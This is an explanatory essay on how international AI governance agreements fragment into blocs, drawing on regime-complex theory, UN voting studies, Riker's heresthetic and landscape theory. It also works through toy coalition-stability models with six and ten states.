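# How International AI Agreements Split into Blocs over National Interests and Values

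## What an international AI agreement is and what it means for one to split

An international AI agreement is an arrangement in which governments commit themselves, more or less firmly, to common aims or rules for artificial intelligence. Most such agreements are recent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, agreed its AI principles in 2019. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) drew on a Council of Europe inventory that lists 166 initiatives from international organisations between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 from national authorities. They say international initiatives have grown because AI's effects cross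 borders and the companies that build it work in many jurisdictions. A government that regulates alone may also fear that countries with looser rules will gain an advantage, which gives it a reason to want common rules.

In spring 2023, three cofounders of OpenAI proposed a single global body for the most powerful AI systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. Less than a year later, the search for one institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governments were by then building many arrangements side by side, with different members and different rules. In this setting, states form blocs, which are groups that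 join, refuse or leave agreements together.

### Kinds of agreement

The least binding kind of international AI agreement is the political declaration, a text that leaders or ministers endorse at a summit. It creates no legal duty, and a government can usually sign it without asking its parliament. The best-known example is the Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023.

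A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Lawyers call treaties and statutes hard law, and declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct soft law. Tallberg and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. Legal form is separate from depth, which is how much an agreement requires states to change what they would otherwise do, so a binding treaty is shallow if it only requires its members to carry on as before.

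Membership organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO have staff, a budget and a procedure for making decisions. Their members meet repeatedly, so they can carry on a dispute over votes and budgets for years before any of them leaves.

In technical networks, which work at a lower level, officials from national agencies exchange information and methods, as the AI safety institutes of several countries have done since their governments launched a network in 2024. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, observe that regulators in such networks sometimes cooperate on enforcement too, but each draws its authority from its own country, and as a group they rarely claim authority over anyone. They therefore have less to fight over, and an agency can stop taking part without publicly withdrawing.

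The category of international AI agreements has loose boundaries, because states also add rules for AI to agreements they made for other purposes. For example, a 2015 amendment added provisions on automated vehicles to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

### Regimes, regime complexes and fragmentation

A regime is the set of rules, norms and bodies that states use to govern an issue together. For a simple problem such as air traffic control, where everyone gains from the same procedures, one regime is enough. Harder issues tend to have several. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the term "regime complex" for a group of overlapping institutions that govern the same issue, with none in charge of the others.

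Alter and Raustiala regard the missing hierarchy as the decisive feature. Inside a country, a court or legislature can settle which of two conflicting rules prevails, but nobody has that agreed power between states. For example, the UN Security Council placed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, on a list of people whose assets governments had to freeze. By its own terms, the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. In 2008 the European Court of Justice nevertheless struck down the European Union's implementing regulation, ruling that it denied Kadi the right to defend himself. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how the Security Council then changed its procedure for removing names from the list.

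AI governance has the same structure. Tallberg and colleagues found no central institution comparable to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in trade. A government that dislikes UNESCO's recommendation can point to the OECD's principles instead, and no higher body decides which text takes precedence.

Fragmentation is the division of governance of one issue among institutions that differ in members, scope or rules. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) use the term neutrally and treat fragmentation as a matter of degree. In the opposite case, every relevant country would follow the same rules, take part in the same decisions and accept the same core commitments. They find such an arrangement hard to find anywhere. Even the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and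 Somalia. Because nearly all governance is fragmented, they distinguish three types of fragmentation.

| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between institutions | One core institution, with close links to the others | Core institutions, with loose links to the others | Different institutions, largely unrelated |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
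| Position of the main actors | All support the same institutions | Some stay outside the main institutions but cooperate with them | Major actors support different institutions |

Their synergistic case is the protection of the ozone layer. Four amendments extended the 1987 Montreal Protocol to new substances. Not every government ratified all of them, but each amendment stayed under the protocol and its parent convention. Climate governance in 2009 was cooperative on the whole. The United States belonged to the UN climate convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialised countries. The links between the institutions were still strong enough to prevent open conflict.

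The paper's example of the conflictive type is plant genetic resources, the issue for which Raustiala and Victor coined the term "regime complex". The Convention on Biological Diversity reaffirms states' sovereign rights over biological resources, while the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) strengthens patents and similar rights. Developing and industrialised countries fought hard over both texts, and the United States did not ratify the biodiversity convention. Governments later concluded regional and bilateral agreements that favoured one approach or the other.

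One issue can show all three types at once and can move from one to another. Biermann and colleagues saw signs of conflict even in climate governance, where the United States backed an Asia-Pacific Partnership in 2005 that departed from key features of the UN regime. They stress that the partnership's founders deliberately set it up because the UN regime existed.

AI governance is not synergistic by these criteria, since no body with near-universal membership sets detailed principles for the others. An early survey, *Mapping global AI governance*, described a fragmented regime centered on the OECD, which would put it close to the cooperative type. Whether it has since become conflictive depends on whether the core norms of the newer bodies contradict those of the older ones and whether the major powers back different bodies.

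### Three forms of split

Cohesion is how far the parties to an agreement stay in it, accept the same text and act together. Parties can do some of these without the others. Governments may sign the same declaration and then ignore it, or disagree over a declaration while their technical agencies continue to share test results. An agreement splits when cohesion breaks down between groups of states.

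A split often begins when some countries refuse to sign. The others go ahead without them, but the more important the missing countries are, the less weight the text carries. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. A refusal may apply to only one text and leave other cooperation intact, as when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

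Members can also leave an agreement, or stay in it and stop cooperating. The economist Albert Hirschman called departure "exit" and complaint from within "voice", and noted that the prospect of exit can strengthen voice. Morse and Keohane add that dissatisfied states often withdraw some or all of their support without leaving. The nearest AI example of departure came in July 2025, when the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the organisation behind the recommendation on AI ethics, at the end of 2026. The example is imperfect because the United States' stated grievances concerned UNESCO as a whole, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that the country had not adopted the recommendation as of March 2024.

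Finally, dissatisfied states may found a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one, which Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. They distinguish it from regime shifting, in which a coalition moves an issue to an existing forum that suits it better. In the 1980s, for example, developing countries were resisting stricter patent rules at the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country has one vote, so industrialised countries moved intellectual property to the trade talks that produced TRIPS. AI diplomacy has also had a small change of venue. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, the G7 group of rich democracies rejected it in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD.

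Under Morse and Keohane's definition, a new organisation is a rival only if an institution with a mission and settled rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition shifts its activity to the new organisation, and the new organisation's rules conflict with the old ones or significantly modify them. The definition excludes disputes within a single organisation. In AI, the obvious candidates are the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, and Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI that the United States launched in December 2025.

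The founders of a new body can choose its members. They may set a values gate, a rule that admits only states professing certain political values. They may also offer club goods, which are benefits that only members receive, such as access to chips or models. A state weighs such an offer against its outside option, which is what it gets if it stays out of the agreement or joins another one. Morse and Keohane argue that a dissatisfied coalition cannot mount a successful challenge without a usable outside option.

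### Values, interests and lasting divisions

*Conflict of interest and value dissensus*, an article in the sociology of conflict, defines a conflict of interest as a discrepancy between what two parties want from a decision about a scarce resource. In AI, scarce resources include advanced chips, market share, access to the best models and military advantage. A dispute over values concerns what a government ought to do or permit, such as whether individual rights limit state surveillance, whether outsiders may judge how a state treats its own citizens, and how far the state should direct companies and speech. Negotiators can divide a quantity or compensate the loser, but they will find it harder to compromise on a principle.

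The article's first proposition is that a conflict grows more intense when the parties explicitly derive their positions on interests from a disagreement over values. In his introduction to a reprint of his 1973 work on the theory, Druckman reports that experiments support this. But negotiations between governments over AI are very different from those experiments, and much will depend on salience, the weight a state gives one issue relative to the others in a negotiation. A government that cares little about a rights clause may concede it in return for chips.

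One clause can easily involve both sorts of dispute. The European Union's AI Act bans certain systems that categorise people by their biometric data, and lawmakers justified the act by appeal to fundamental rights. If negotiators copied the ban into an international agreement, it would restrict what police forces may do and close markets to the companies that sell the systems. A government could reject it to protect its sovereignty, its exports, or both, and its public explanation would not establish which.

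Domestic politics also mixes interests and values. China's 2023 rules on generative AI serve a political aim by restricting content related to the "subversion of state power", yet the Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese policymakers had already relaxed some rules for fear of stifling industry. France, Germany and Italy are all bound by the EU's commitments on rights, but they had misgivings about strict rules for foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) for much the same reason.

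Either sort of dispute becomes harder to contain when it follows a cleavage, a lasting division that puts states in the same camps on many questions. Political scientists coined the term for divisions between groups within a society. Bartolini (2011), in *Cleavages, social and political*, applies it to divisions that closely connect people's social position, beliefs and behaviour. Votes in the UN General Assembly suggest that states have something comparable. Voeten (2000) found that voting after the Cold War fell mostly along a single line, with Western countries at one end and a bloc that frequently clashed with the West, particularly the United States, at the other. Countries' positions on that line were remarkably stable across years and subjects. Democracy and wealth each independently helped predict a country's position, so neither values nor money alone explains the pattern.

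A cross-cutting cleavage divides states that are on the same side of another division. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) identified conflict between the rich North and the poorer South as a stable second dimension in voting from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. Blocs are probably looser where such a cleavage exists, because an opponent on one question may be an ally on the next. One could form over AI, since a poorer democracy could side with Europe on surveillance and with China on access to technology.

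### The main actors in late 2026

The main actors are the United States, China, the European Union and the states of the Global South, among which India has sought a leading role. The United Nations is the forum they all share. The Carnegie Endowment describes the American approach as market-driven, the Chinese as state-driven and the European as rights-driven, labels that come from older disputes over the internet and simplify all three. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents AI as a race for global dominance. It appeals to both values and interests, accusing international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and criticizing Chinese companies' influence on technical standards. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, presents governance as a way to protect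 each state's sovereignty and its equal right to develop AI. The European Union says it aims to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law without hampering innovation. India has promoted a model for the Global South that encourages domestic innovation while keeping citizens safe. Policy discussions in developing countries have tended to focus more on how AI could help development than on the dangers that concern richer governments.

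## How a dispute over values divides states that agree about safety

Governments with very different ideas about AI still fear some of the same things. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks on infrastructure or nuclear command systems, help for terrorists who want biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The article draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026), the think tank found that American, Chinese and European policies on the worst risks increasingly complement one another, as do those of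 India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

Some details of their approaches to safety also match. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese technical framework both single out models trained with around 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. A draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar threshold. In June 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. The Shanghai AI Lab requires tests for extreme risks before release.

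This evidence is weaker than it looks because the American scheme is voluntary, the bill is only a draft, and the Emirati framework on the article's list belongs to a company, G42. The article also describes the four risks as undisputed, but then calls loss of control the most debated. The Strategic Foresight Group is arguing for a global compact, so it has a reason to stress agreement. Still, officials in very different political systems have chosen similar tools, though none of these tools obliges one government to do anything for another.

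Talks between Washington and Beijing are better evidence because the two governments were dealing with each other. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not settle on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue".

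Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

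Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said before the trip that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI.

So states share enough concern to form a group, provided it sticks to the dangers of AI. The Bletchley summit roughly did that. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the summit focused explicitly on advanced capabilities and extreme risks, while the UN, the OECD and other forums dealt with wider social questions.

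### How a new issue breaks the group

Suppose several states have formed a group because they fear the same danger, and one of them proposes a clause on values, such as one on state surveillance. The states disagree about surveillance and may have done so for decades. That disagreement alone does no harm, since allies disagree about many things they never bring up.

The trouble starts when the new issue becomes more salient, whether because of a scandal, an election or the way politicians talk. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) takes an argument that the political scientist Tom Casier developed from relations between the European Union and Russia and applies it to advanced AI. Casier holds that issues are not inherently vital but become so when politicians present them as core national interests. On this view, chip sales can go from routine business to a matter of national survival within a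 year.

Once governments care about the clause, negotiators have to agree on its wording. If they write what most members want, or a compromise near it, the text moves away from what the minority wants. Those members still want the safety benefit, but they now have to accept a text they dislike to get it. If several of them have the same complaint, they can found a smaller group with a text that suits them. They leave if they prefer a smaller safety benefit with a text they like to a larger one with a text they dislike, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

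In Casier's case, trade and energy cooperation between the EU and Russia survived a deep security crisis, and conflict spread to these areas mainly through deliberate decisions such as sanctions. By analogy, a dispute over values may not spread to a safety agreement unless someone decides to bring it in. Max expects technical cooperation on AI to continue alongside strategic rivalry. The events of November 2026 only partly fit this expectation, because the two leaders reached their understanding on military AI, where the stakes are highest, while their governments were in dispute over commercial chips.

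### An illustrative example with six states

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Six states belong to a safety agreement. Each member receives a benefit equal to the number of members, and outsiders receive nothing, so the benefit is a club good. The agreement also has a values clause, which can take any position on a line. Four states (the majority) want the clause at 0, and two (the minority) want it at 1. The clause is set at the mean of the members' preferred positions, which is 1/3 with all six states in the agreement. Each member loses w times the square of the distance between its preferred position and the clause, where w is the clause's salience.

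A majority state is 1/3 away from the text, so it gets 6 − w/9. A minority state is 2/3 away and gets 6 − 4w/9. If the two minority states leave together, they can write a text at 1, lose nothing to distance, and get 2 each. They do better by leaving when 6 − 4w/9 is less than 2, that is, when w exceeds 9. A minority state that left alone would get only 1, so it would not leave until w exceeded 11.25.

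| Salience (w) | Each majority state, if all stay | Each minority state, if all stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.33 | 3.33 | Everyone stays |
| 10 | 4.89 | 1.56 | The minority leaves unless the majority compensates it |
| 15 | 4.33 | −0.67 | The minority leaves, and the majority cannot pay enough to stop it |
| 20 | 3.78 | −2.89 | Both camps prefer to part |
| *After a split, at any w* | *4* | *2* | |

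When w is between 9 and 11.25, each of the two minority states gains by leaving only if the other leaves too, so it matters whether they can coordinate. But the first to leave might not be alone for long, because its departure would move the text to 1/5 and leave the other with a payoff of 5 − 16w/25. At w = 10 that payoff is −1.4, so the other state would soon follow. A state that foresees this has reason to leave as soon as w passes 9.

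The majority has a reason to prevent the split, because each of its members would drop to 4. At w = 10, each of the two minority states gets 0.44 less inside the agreement than it could get outside, or 0.89 less for the pair. The four majority states can give up 0.89 each, or 3.56 in total, before the four would be better off without the minority. They can easily cover the gap with money, chips or support on another issue. They could also change the text. At w = 10, any position between about 0.37 and 0.45 keeps both camps in without a payment.

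When w is above 12, no transfer can leave both camps better off together than apart. If all six states stay, they get 36 − 4w/3 in total. If they split, the majority gets 16 and the minority 4, and that total of 20 is larger than the joint total once w exceeds 12. Changing the text wouldn't help, because it is already at the mean of the states' positions, which has the smallest sum of squared distances. Any other text would lower the joint total further.

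The majority itself would want to split only when 6 − w/9 falls below 4, which happens when w is above 18. When w is between 12 and 18, the majority regrets the split but would have to give up too much to prevent it. It may sincerely believe that the minority has stopped caring about safety, though the minority values safety exactly as much as before.

The sizes of the camps affect when states would leave without compensation, but not when compensation fails. Without payment, a lone dissenter among the six would be 5/6 away from the text and would leave once w exceeded 7.2, while two camps of three would stay together up to 12. In both cases, compensation still fails once w exceeds 12. Differences between the states themselves would change this result. If the minority built most of the world's advanced models, for example, its departure would reduce the others' safety by far more than two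 units, and they could pay more to keep it.

If the drafters drop the values clause, every state gets 6, whatever w is. A breakaway group of four would give each member at most 4, so nobody leaves. This assumes that the majority states lose nothing when the text omits their values. Suppose instead that each of them gains an extra amount v from seeing its values in the text. A four-member agreement with the clause is then worth 4 + v to each, so they prefer it to the six-member agreement without the clause once v exceeds 2. For a government that regards silence about rights as a concession, v may well be that high.

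### Cross-cutting and reinforcing cleavages

A dispute over values is more dangerous when it divides states along the same lines as disputes over trade and security. Political scientists call such divisions reinforcing. The usual view is that cross-cutting divisions, which group states differently on different issues, keep politics calm because no one loses every time.

*Crosscutting Cleavages and Political Conflicts* (Gordon, Le Bihan and Landa, 2015) presents a simple model of the usual view. Three equal groups, A, B and C, take positions on two issues, and the two groups closest to each other ally and set policy halfway between them. If A wants 0 on both issues while B and C want 1 on both, B and C ally and get exactly what they want, leaving A about 1.41 (the square root of 2) away from the policy. If C instead agrees with A on one issue, C can ally with either A or B. The excluded group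 is then only about 1.12 away from the policy and has some hope of being included next time.

The paper uses Rae and Taylor's (1970) measure of this, which is the share of all pairs that are on the same side of one division and on opposite sides of the other. The share is zero in the first version of the example and two-thirds after C changes position.

But the result depends on every disagreement being the same size. Gordon and colleagues keep A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 1), which puts policy at (½, ½), and place C far from both at (−2, 2). C is then about 2.92 away from the policy. If C moves to (0, 4), it shares A's position on one issue and the measure of cross-cutting rises, but C is unhappier because it is now about 3.54 away. A government that agrees with the democracies about testing models but is very far from them on surveillance is in a similar situation.

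Scholars have also disagreed about how the salience of a cross-cutting issue affects conflict. Rabushka and Shepsle argued in 1972 that such an issue calms conflict only if people care about it. Robert Dahl had argued earlier that it does so only if people care about some issues less than others. The model fully supports neither claim, since a change in salience sometimes makes the excluded group more content and sometimes less.

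In Gordon and colleagues' model, alliances can change when one issue becomes more salient, even if no group changes its position. They give one issue a weight of ω and the other a weight of 1 − ω, and they measure the distance between two groups as the square root of the weighted sum of their squared differences. In one of their cross-cutting cases, A is at (0, 0), B is at (1, 1) and C is at (¾, −½). If the first coordinate is safety and the second is values, with ω as the weight on values, C's nearest partner is B when ω is close to zero, because they almost agree on safety. C is equally close to A and B when ω reaches 0.2, and above that its nearest partner is A. At 0.2, values have only a quarter of the weight of safety.

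In the 1830s American national politics was mostly about tariffs and a national bank, and the Whig party had members on both sides of the slavery question. Southern Whigs could work with Democrats to keep abolitionist petitions out of the House of Representatives. By 1853 slavery had replaced economics as the main division in Congress. The Whigs collapsed, the Republicans replaced them, and the divisions over slavery and economics no longer cut across each other. The Civil War began in 1861. In Britain between 1688 and 1742, by contrast, landowners disagreed about religious toleration, and the tolerant ones stayed in coalition with financiers through compromises over religion, the succession and the land tax.

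A faction inside a country, as in these cases, may put up with losing because the alternative is rebellion. A state can usually leave an AI agreement with far less to lose, so the agreement depends more on cross-cutting cleavages to hold its members together. Access to technology could be such a cleavage. According to GCSP, India and many countries of the Global South already judge AI governance partly by who gets to use the best models.

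### Raising an issue in order to split a majority

If a new issue can rearrange alliances, a losing politician has a reason to look for one. The American political scientist William Riker built a theory around this idea and called the skill of finding and using such issues heresthetic. In *The art of political manipulation* (1986), he illustrated it with twelve stories, including one about Abraham Lincoln's debates with Stephen Douglas.

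Riker started from the mathematical result that if all positions lie on one line, the median position defeats every other in a majority vote and is therefore a stable winner. *Leadership, manipulation and democracy* contrasts Anthony Downs's well-known model of elections, which relies on this result, with Riker's view that politics has more than one dimension and usually no equilibrium. Suppose three equal groups of states rank three texts: safety alone (S), safety with rights (R), and safety with development aid (D). One group ranks them S, R, D, another R, D, S, and the third D, S, R. A majority prefers S to R, a majority prefers R to D, and a majority prefers D to S, so whichever text is proposed, another can defeat it. *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (Nurmi, 1983) identifies this disequilibrium, strategic voting and control of the agenda as the drivers of political change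 in Riker's theory.

Lincoln's 1858 debate with Stephen Douglas shows how a dispute over values can divide a coalition. Douglas, a Democrat, was defending his Senate seat in Illinois, and his party had supporters in both North and South. At Freeport, Lincoln asked him whether settlers could lawfully keep slavery out of a territory before it became a state. Saying no would have hurt Douglas in Illinois. He said yes and kept his seat, but the answer angered Southern Democrats. The party split in 1860, and Lincoln won the presidency with about 40 percent of the vote. Douglas's supporters had disagreed about slavery all along, and Lincoln's question made it harder for them to avoid the subject.

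A government could try the same at an AI summit. If most participants favoured strict testing and it did not, it could propose a clause that part of the majority would find hard to refuse and another part could not accept. A clause on human rights might separate European governments from China, with the Europeans in favour and China opposed. A clause on non-interference in domestic affairs could also separate them, with the positions reversed. In one respect this is easier at a summit than in a legislature, where the new issue has to win votes because members who lose are still bound by the result. At a summit, the issue only has to make signing less attractive than staying out.

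Motives are hard to establish, though. Governments raise human rights because they believe in them, because voters expect it, or to embarrass a rival, and the clause would read the same in each case. If the sponsor had opposed the safety provisions from the start, or had shown little interest in the new issue before, that would be some evidence of manipulation.

### Landscape theory

Riker explains how one majority comes apart. Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett (1993), in *A landscape theory of aggregation*, tried to predict which camps a whole set of countries would form. They gave every pair of countries a propensity, which is positive if the two tend to get along and negative if they tend to clash, and they gave every country a size. For any division of the countries into two camps, they then calculated what they called its energy:

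E = Σ sᵢ × sⱼ × pᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ, added up over every pair of countries i and j

Here s is a country's size, p is the pair's propensity, and d is 0 if the two countries are in the same camp and 1 if they are in different camps. Separating friends raises the energy and separating enemies lowers it. The theory predicts a low-energy division in which no single country could lower the total by changing sides. In the landscape of the title, every possible division is a point and its energy is the height of the ground. As countries change sides, the division moves downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley.

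Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on Europe before the Second World War. Hatamian later repeated the calculation in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*. The calculation covers 17 countries: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, and twelve others that had a defence or neutrality pact with one of them. Each country's size comes from an index of population, industry and military strength. Ethnic conflict, a border dispute and a recent war each lower a pair's propensity by 1. A shared type of government (democratic, fascist or communist) raises it by 1 and a different type lowers it by 1. Religion counts in a similar way, and all five factors have equal weight.

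There are 65,536 ways to divide 17 countries into two camps. With data for 1936, the formula's lowest-energy division matched the wartime alignment, except that it placed Poland and Portugal with the Axis. With data for 1939, only Portugal was misplaced. The formula had no weights tuned to fit the wartime alignment.

The model does little to separate the effects of values and interests, because its propensities combine both. Religion and type of government are closer to values, borders and past wars are closer to interests, and all were weighted equally for convenience. Equal weights also ignore salience, or how much each issue matters to the states, but this is easy to add. In the six-state example, every pair scores +1 for agreeing on safety and either +1 or −1 on values. If values have a weight of ω and safety has a weight of 1 − ω, two states with opposite values have a propensity of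 1 − 2ω. This is negative when ω exceeds ½, and the division with the lowest energy then puts the four states in one camp and the two in the other.

The sharpest criticism came from the physicist Serge Galam, whose *Fragmentation versus Stability in Bimodal Coalitions* (1996) showed that for any division of countries, some set of propensities makes it the lowest-energy one. A correct prediction therefore confirms only that the researchers calculated the propensities well. Galam is right about the formula, but his criticism is a little unfair to Axelrod and Bennett's test, because they took their propensities from historical records instead of working backwards from the war. However, they chose the five factors decades after the war, when they already knew who had fought whom.

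Galam also objected to their use of the word "frustration". In physics, it describes a system that has several equally good arrangements and cannot settle into one. Three equally hostile countries are an example, because splitting them into two camps always puts two enemies together, and the three ways of doing this have the same energy. Galam found nothing like this in the European data. *Some recent attempts to simulate the Heider balance problem*, a later review, defends the original wording because the model does have more than one stable state. Having multiple stable states matters for prediction. *Axelrod and Bennett's model of competing bimodal coalitions* counts two stable divisions in the European case and notes that a simulation could end in either, depending on where it began.

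The restriction to two camps is a more serious problem for AI. Hatamian added a neutral camp, and Portugal moved into it by itself. In the original model, a country that likes all others equally joins the larger camp, because that separates it from fewer friends. A neutral camp halfway between the two does not change this, since it is never strictly better than the larger camp. Hatamian therefore had to build the attraction of neutrality into the model, by setting the neutral camp's distance from each of the others at less than half the distance between them. He also found that without a neutral camp, Portugal joined the Allies if propensities faded over roughly 2,000 kilometres.

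Even three camps would be too few to describe AI diplomacy, because a state can sign one group's declaration and join another group's organisation in the same year. Unlike a country at war, which can hardly fight on both sides, a state can divide its membership of AI bodies between groups.

Galam's own model may be more useful here because it separates two countries' local relationship from the benefits each gets by belonging to a large coalition. During the Cold War the coalition benefits were larger, so local quarrels hardly affected who sided with whom. When the Eastern coalition disappeared, those quarrels mattered again, and in the model the East fragments while the West remains stable. If Washington and Beijing each offered their partners enough chips, AI models and investment, differences over values within each camp might matter very little.

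### Whether values are fixed and lie on one line

The six-state example assumes that each state's values are fixed and that a single number can describe them. Voeten's finding that UN voting after the Cold War varied mostly along one stable dimension gives this some support. But Bailey and Voeten found a North–South dimension in earlier decades, which is a reason for caution, especially since access to AI depends partly on wealth.

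The prediction depends a good deal on the number of lines along which states disagree. Suppose the two minority states object to different things, one to a clause on surveillance and the other to a clause on state control of companies. The four majority states are then at (0, 0), and the dissenters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each as far from the majority as before. The text sits at (1/6, 1/6), and each dissenter gets 6 − 13w/18. Leaving together is no longer attractive, because the dissenters also disagree with each other, and a joint text halfway between them would lower each one's payoff by w/2. Each does better by leaving alone once w exceeds about 6.9. The agreement therefore breaks earlier than in the original example, into one group and two separate states instead of two blocs.

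A measure with one dimension would miss this difference. Selway (2011), in *The Measurement of Cross-cutting Cleavages and Other Multidimensional Cleavage Structures*, noted that researchers who study ethnic divisions had only single-dimensional measures of diversity, and built measures of how several divisions overlap. A study of AI blocs would need similar measures, with separate positions on surveillance, sovereignty, control of companies and access to technology.

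Whether values are fixed is harder to test, because an observer who sees only a state's departure cannot tell whether its position changed or the issue became more salient to it. In the six-state example with one line, the minority leaves together when w times the square of the distance between the camps exceeds 9. If the camps are 1 apart, the minority leaves when w rises from 8 to 10. It also leaves if w stays at 8 and its position moves from 1 to 1.1, which raises the product to 9.68. To tell a change in position from a change in salience, an observer would have to know what the government said and did about the same issue when no AI agreement was at stake.

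## When states gain by leaving, staying out or founding a rival body

States with the same values and the same fears about AI may still fail to keep an agreement together. In the six-state example, outsiders received nothing, so any state that left lost its benefits. But a real safety agreement would also protect countries outside it. If several governments stop their companies from releasing a model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon, people everywhere are safer, including those in countries that didn't sign and left their own companies free to compete.

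Environmental treaties have the same problem, because one country's pollution cuts help others whether or not they make cuts themselves. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, started from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties, so countries can refuse to join and members can withdraw. An agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that staying must be in each member's interest.

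Economists call an agreement internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Both conditions depend on what the other states would do next, since a departure may cause the whole agreement to collapse or change very little.

### Ten identical states

The numbers in this example are again illustrative. Ten identical states with identical values each decide whether to follow a safety rule. Each state that complies gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 and takes on a burden of 3.5. A state acting alone would take on 3.5 to gain 1, so no state complies without an agreement. If all ten comply, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. In an agreement with k members, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

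Three members would lose 0.5 each, so an agreement needs at least four, who gain 0.5 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop complying because they would otherwise lose, and the leaver gets 0. All four therefore stay. An outsider gets 4 without complying but would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a fifth member, so it stays out. An agreement that began with five members would soon shrink, because any one of them could leave and get 4 while the other four kept complying.

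An agreement with four members would produce a total gain of 26 for the ten states, compared with 65 if all complied, and the six outsiders would get 24 of the 26. With a hundred states, the stable agreement would still have four members and would achieve only 4 percent of the possible gain. Barrett similarly found, using two different models, that agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

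Wide membership is not necessarily a good sign either. In this example, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost. At a cost of 8.5, nine of the ten states join, but even full compliance would produce a total gain of only 15. At a cost of 1.5, full compliance would produce 85, but only two states join, because two are enough to make the agreement worthwhile for its members and the other eight can rely on them.

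These results assume that the remaining members keep cooperating whenever they benefit from it. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the literature has two competing concepts of stability. If the other nine states would all stop complying as soon as one left, the leaver would give up 6.5 and get nothing, so an agreement of all ten would hold. But the nine could get 5.5 each by continuing to cooperate, so their threat to stop is hard to believe. In one of Barrett's models, states can punish each other over many rounds, but only in ways they would not later agree to call off.

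### Club goods and rival leaders

An agreement can attract more members by offering a club good, such as access to chips. Without it, an outsider that joins loses 3.5 and gains 1 from its own compliance, a net loss of 2.5. If the club good is worth at least 2.5 to each member, all ten states join, assuming indifferent states choose to join, and none gains by leaving.

A club good that is too small can shrink an agreement. Suppose the good is worth 1 to each state, and a state receives it only while complying. Three members would then get 0.5 each, so they would continue without a fourth. The fourth gets 1.5 as a member but 3 as an outsider, so it leaves, and the stable agreement shrinks from four members to three. A modest programme of technical assistance could therefore benefit existing members without attracting new ones.

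TRIPS, the trade agreement on patents and similar rights, shows how strongly a large club good can draw states into an agreement. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries accepted the stricter rules in TRIPS because refusing would have excluded them from the new trade system's tariff reductions. These countries had also wrongly expected the talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, so the club good may not fully explain why they accepted.

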